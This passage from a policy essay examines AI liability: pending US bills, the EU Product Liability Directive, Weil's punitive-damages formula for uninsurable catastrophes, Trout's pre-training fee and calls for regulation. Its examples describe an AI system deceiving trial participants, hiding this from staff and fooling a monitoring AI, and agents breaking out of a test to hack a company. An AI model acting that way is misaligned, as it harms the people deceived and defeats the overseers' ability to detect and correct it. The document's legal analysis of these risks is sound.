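Congress could also stop states from passing the ARCH Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models but leave rules on how people use AI in place. The ARCH Act covers both training and release, so a developer could reasonably argue that the proposal would override it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, in return for a federal duty of care and a federal power to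 block unsafe models. The power to block a release would work even against a harm that would leave nobody to sue.

Several federal proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers, but the clearest of them requires fault. In October 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers had failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, what the agents could do. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* also quotes Murphy saying that executives should face prison. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

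Both parties had reasons to take up the subject by the end of the year. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing their own liability bills for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

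### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may get guidance without a new statute. In 2024, the American Law Institute announced Geistfeld's project on civil liability for AI. The Institute is drafting principles instead of a Restatement, as it does when there is too little settled case law to summarise. Principles are addressed partly to legislatures, and courts are free to ignore them. Such projects usually take years. The result may disappoint supporters of strict liability if it follows Geistfeld's preference for judging defects by what consumers expect.

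### Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the EU's new product rules made the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that dropping it would leave victims with uncertain law and benefit the largest technology companies.

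The EU has kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Victims must prove a defect but do not have to prove fault. A court can presume the defect if the technology is too complicated for them to prove it and they show that a defect is likely. Consumer groups wanted this presumption to help people who cannot inspect complex software, while industry groups complained that it nearly reversed the burden of proof.

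The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not recover anything.

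Developers can also escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence for that kind of product. In Europe, the defence might therefore excuse some of the unpredictable AI failures that Weil wants strict liability to cover.

The 1985 law let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, and the new directive drops that option. It also allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation schemes for victims whose claims fail because the company responsible is insolvent or no longer exists. Such a scheme could pay victims of a bankrupt AI developer.

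## Proposals to charge developers for catastrophes nobody could sue over

Strict liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it, and none to prevent one that would leave nobody able to sue. Some writers would therefore charge the developer before the disaster, while the courts still work and it can still pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that courts do this by adding punitive damages when the same conduct causes a smaller accident. He was still presenting the idea in February 2026, according to a notice of a talk at Harvard (2026).

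### Paying for what might have happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures others into joining. It hides this from the staff and fools a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants.

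Under ordinary rules, the developer would owe $10 million. Weil would also have the jury consider what else the system might have done. A system that deceives people and covers it up could have waited until it was able to do something far worse. Because the developer presumably thought the system was safe, it could not have been confident that any failure would be this mild.

Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

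0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court would award that sum as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

American courts ordinarily award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this condition, because a careful developer can also create a risk that it will never have to pay for. He builds on an argument by Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, each of those who sue must collect ten times her loss for the injurer to pay for all the harm. Nobody could be held liable after human extinction, so Weil would charge developers for that risk in advance.

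In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil admitted that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell and were unlikely to follow him. Many lawyers think punitive damages are meant to express society's disapproval, a purpose that fits badly when the developer took reasonable care. But a state legislature could remove the condition by statute.

### How the formula divides the money

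Weil's formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from all catastrophes the developer could not pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system.

E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve her expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the same measure averaged over all compensable harm.

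Suppose the clinical trial system also has an ordinary software bug that gives other patients the wrong dose and causes a further $10 million of harm. Preventing the deception would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so E_P is 1 for the deceived participants. Fixing the bug would reduce it only a little, so E_P is 0.2 for the other patients. The average is 0.6. The deceived participants would share $2 billion × ½ × (1 ÷ 0.6), or about $1.67 billion, and the other patients would share about $333 million.

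To estimate N, Weil suggests testing the model for each way it might cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would judge the chance that the model is capable of causing the catastrophe that way, and the chance that it would do so if capable. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of the first and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the second would add $100 million to N. The total would be a lower bound, since evaluators will not think of every way a model could cause a catastrophe.

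Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it when training or deploying the system. Withdrawing the system after it failed would not reduce the charge, even if almost no risk remains. Jurors also should not raise their estimate simply because something went wrong, although Weil told Filan that the way a system fails can reveal what the developer should have known. Jurors would find it hard to maintain that distinction after weeks of evidence about people the system deceived.

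The court also needs a cutoff above which harm is too large to pay for. Weil's paper assumed a cutoff of $1 trillion, but in the interview he put the largest existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He would start with a low cutoff and let a developer raise it by showing that it could insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay punitive damages only for the risk of harm above $100 billion, because ordinary damages would cover harm up to that amount.

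### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down very large punitive awards under the Constitution's ban on states taking property without due process of law. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor found that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. A jury gave him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was still grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct.

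In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial award has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, 4.5 percent of the expected harm Weil wants the developer to pay for.

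Higher ratios are possible. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The main opinion quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. Weil's reasoning is very similar, except that the man with the gun is reckless.

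*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people in deciding how blameworthy the defendant was, but may not punish the defendant directly for injuring people who are not in the case. The potential harm that counts, the Court added, is harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all of N is potential harm to other people.

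Weil thinks a statute might overcome these objections, because it would warn developers in advance what they could owe, and lack of fair warning was one of the Court's reasons in *Gore*. The statute would not clearly overcome *Williams*, where the justices also worried that a company cannot defend itself against claims by people who are not in court. A developer in Weil's scheme could at least call experts to dispute the size of the risk. A legislature might do better to collect the money itself as a tax or fee, without calling it punishment.

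### One accident in ten projects

Suppose the courts allowed the full award. A developer starts a project with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is

0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

If only one such project in ten causes a smaller accident that somebody can sue over, the other nine developers pay nothing. The tenth must then pay $800 billion for the average payment to equal the expected harm.

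Weil's formula gives this figure if C_T is the compensable harm the developer should have expected beforehand. With a 1 in 10 chance of a $10 million accident, C_T is $1 million, so the victims of an actual $10 million accident receive ten times N. But he suggests that in practice a jury could add up the compensable harm the system had done. C_T would then be $10 million, the award would be only $80 billion, and developers would on average pay a tenth of the harm they should expect to cause. His clinical trial example also undercharges developers, because they pay exactly the expected harm, with no allowance for systems that never have a revealing accident.

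The larger award is the right one in theory, but hardly any company could pay it. The table assumes a developer with $131 billion, about what Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public, and leaves out ordinary damages and any earnings from the project.

| Chance of a compensable accident | Award needed to cover the risk | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion |
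| 50% | $160 billion | $65.5 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $1.3 billion |

In the interview, Weil described a project with the same one in a million risk and a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion. Its expected profit is $50 billion, so a developer that expected to pay $80 billion would abandon it. If the chance of a compensable accident is 10 percent, the developer expects to pay only $13.1 billion and goes ahead. Punitive damages were supposed to deal with firms that cannot pay for the harm, but they fail here because the firm cannot pay the punitive damages either.

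### Compulsory insurance

To address this problem, Weil proposes requiring liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The coverage required for training would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and the coverage required for deployment would depend on those found in testing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the amount. The developer could go ahead if it found an affordable policy or investors willing to put up the required amount.

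Developers would then have to pay before any accident, even if they did not believe AI could cause a catastrophe. In the example, an insurer that covered the $800 billion award would charge at least $80 billion, the whole expected harm. But Weil thinks the largest policy insurers now sell is $10 billion, one-eightieth of the award. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a statute would have to change that rule.

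The requirement would in effect prohibit any project whose developer could not get a policy, and it would also limit risk. If insurers will cover at most $10 billion and one project in ten has a compensable accident, a developer can insure the award only if N is below $1 billion, which means a chance of extinction below 1 in 80 million. If insurers became willing to cover $100 billion, the law would permit ten times as much risk without making anyone exposed to it safer.

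An insurer would also care only about the smaller accidents that lead to punitive awards, because extinction would leave nobody to file a claim.

### Accidents that never happen, and accidents that developers hide

Weil accepts that his scheme does not work well if developers can be confident that no smaller accident will come before a catastrophe. The scheme can work even if no such accident happens, as long as developers think one is likely and take care to avoid it.

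Filan suggested that an AI system dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe might also hide well enough to give no warning. Weil replied that a system with a narrow goal might reveal itself early. The clinical trial system, for example, might have no reason to hide once the trial was over. Another system might reveal itself by trying something ambitious and failing. He granted that some kinds of catastrophe might have no smaller version, and that governments would need other tools for those.

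One near miss came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Other near misses would produce no lawsuit. Suppose police arrested a terrorist who had used a model to make a pathogen but had not yet released it. The developer would have come close to causing a disaster, but nobody would have been injured, so there would be no plaintiff and no award.

Developers could also remove the accidents without removing the danger. A developer might train its system never to deceive people in clinical trials but leave in place whatever made it willing to deceive them. Weil calls this a real worry. His formula guards against it by putting most of the award on accidents closely linked to the catastrophic risk, and by making the award for each accident larger as accidents become rarer. Halving the number of accidents therefore doesn't reduce the punitive damages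 a developer pays.

The second safeguard works only while the developer can pay. In the table, a developer that cuts the chance of a compensable accident from 50 to 10 percent saves more than $52 billion in expected payments, even if the chance of extinction stays the same. An insurer would have the same reason to push for measures that prevent compensable accidents.

Lawsuits also take years, and a company awaiting a ruinous judgment may take more risks in the meantime. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little to lose from a second disaster, but a new and more powerful model might earn enough to save it. His argument concerns a first harm large enough to bankrupt the developer, but Weil's awards would put developers in the same position after much smaller accidents.

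### A fee before each training run

Government has often taken on risks that private insurers would not, such as terrorism and nuclear accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that it also act as insurer of last resort for AI, covering disasters that private insurers would not. Any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk.

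Trout objects that Weil's plan might violate the due process clause and would change punitive damages for every kind of lawsuit, not just those about AI. Trout also argues that smaller accidents linked to catastrophic risk might be hard to find, that juries would reach very different estimates, and that developers might conclude that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

Weil told Filan that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is true only if the developer can pay every award, because bankruptcy reduces what it pays on high awards but not on low ones. Suppose the right charge is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion pays either $20 billion or everything it has, an average of $60 billion.

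A fee collected in advance avoids this problem and does not depend on an accident. In the example, the developer would have to pay $80 billion before training and could not start without it. The fee would not be increased tenfold to account for projects that never go visibly wrong.

To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. Developers know most about their own models but would pay less if everyone thought the models were safe. Trout would therefore score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method published by the psychologist Dražen Prelec in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

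ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ share they predicted)

If 30 percent of experts put a risk above 1 in 10,000 but the group had typically predicted 15 percent, everyone who gave that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer rarer than predicted scores below zero. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each expert should therefore expect her honest opinion to be more common than the group predicts, and she does best by giving it. Experts also score points for accurate predictions.

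Trout would ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee, require most of the experts to be independent, and fine anyone who colluded. Developers could also share what they know about a risk without revealing trade secrets. But because the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, experts who sincerely shared the same mistake would score well, and without past catastrophes to check against, nobody could show that they were wrong.

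The fee might also depend on the wrong thing. The American government used to charge nuclear operators for its indemnity by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, and Trout points out that this gave them no incentive to reduce risk except by building a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training. A developer could lower it by training a smaller model, but perhaps not by making a model of the same size safer. Weil objects to a tax on AI for this reason. A carbon tax is fair because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two equally large models can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

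Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, which every developer needs but each would rather leave to the others. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive

(√1,000,000 + √1,000,000 + √1,000,000 + √1,000,000)² = $16 million

A project to which one developer gave $4 million would receive only that $4 million.

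In a footnote, Trout concedes that the government could not pay after an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, then, the scheme is only a tax. It does work as insurance for harm that bankrupts a company but leaves the state intact, and there it charges developers for help that the government would probably have to give anyway.

### Regulation before harm

Ramakrishnan argues that no version of liability will be enough for frontier AI. His main reason, apart from insolvency, is that liability discourages developers from looking for risks, since what they find can become evidence against them. This is true of any dangerous product, but he thinks it is especially worrying for AI because the companies that build the models have most of the expertise and information needed to understand them, so it is unclear who else could find the risks.

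Weil's proposal would make this problem worse in one respect. N depends partly on what the developer knew, so a nervous company might avoid running the evaluations that would help a jury estimate N. Weil would also charge a developer for what it should have known, but a jury would have trouble deciding what the developer would have found in a test that nobody ran.

Ramakrishnan lists several ways legislators could try to change these incentives. They could add extra damages when a company failed to find and disclose a harm or failed to hire independent investigators. They could also make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired such investigators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer took and that might have prevented the harm. Personal liability might matter more to an executive than the company's bankruptcy, though executives, like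 the company, could not pay for most of a catastrophe.

He doubts that these measures would be enough, because any threat of liability gives a company a reason to hide information. He thinks the law should instead require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and let government officials or independent firms check that they do it properly. In a 2024 newspaper article he had called detailed regulation premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

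Weil argues that regulators have the same difficulty as juries in estimating how large the risks are, and must do it earlier and with less information. They must then decide what developers should do about those risks. Regulation is good at making companies adopt known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for methods that no regulator has thought of.

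That is a good argument against relying on detailed safety rules, but a weaker one against Ramakrishnan's proposal, because an inspector can check how thoroughly a developer has looked for dangers without knowing in advance what they are. Weil accepts that liability has gaps. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI responded by releasing something dangerous too soon, no court would hold Meta liable. Weil would also consider government help against hackers working for foreign states, which companies may be unable to keep out on their own.

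The two positions are closer than they look, because compulsory insurance is also a form of prior regulation. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to satisfy an insurer under Weil's scheme and an inspector under Ramakrishnan's. Inspection is more useful for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, because the inspector asks whether the disaster will happen, while the insurer asks whether the developer can cover the possible awards.

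### The need for a probability

Under strict liability, nobody has to estimate the odds of harm, because a quarry owner whose blasting is more dangerous than he believed pays damages more often. A charge for a catastrophe that has not happened has no such correction, so somebody has to estimate the probability, and the charge depends directly on that estimate. If the chance of extinction in the example is one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the expected harm falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. If it is one in 100,000, the expected harm rises to $800 billion. Experts on AI disagree about the probability by much more than this factor of 100.

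The value placed on a life also matters. Weil notes that American tort awards for deaths are usually lower than the value regulators use, partly because they do not count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. He would change this rule. Counting future generations would make N far larger still.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. This is largely right, but some policies need a more precise estimate than others. A regulator can require a developer to keep its models from escaping without deciding whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand. But a jury setting damages under Weil's proposal has to decide, because the second figure leads to an award a thousand times larger.

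### Permission without consent

A perfectly accurate charge would still let developers take the risk. A company worth $1 trillion could raise $80 billion, pay Trout's fee and start training, even if the 8 billion people at risk objected.

Most of them would also receive nothing. Weil's punitive damages would go to the people injured in the smaller accident, with a portion for an AI safety fund. Trout's fees would go to the government, which would return some to the industry as research grants. Safety research could benefit everybody by lowering the risk, but it is not a payment that anyone can accept or refuse.

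Nozick considered a rule that would pay everyone exposed to a danger, whether or not it hurt them. Dividing $80 billion among 8 billion people would give each person $10. Many people accept a one in a million chance of death for less, for example by driving a few hundred miles to see a friend. But they choose to make the trip, and if they die on it, their families and everyone else normally survive. Neither scheme would let someone refuse $10 for a small chance that everybody dies.
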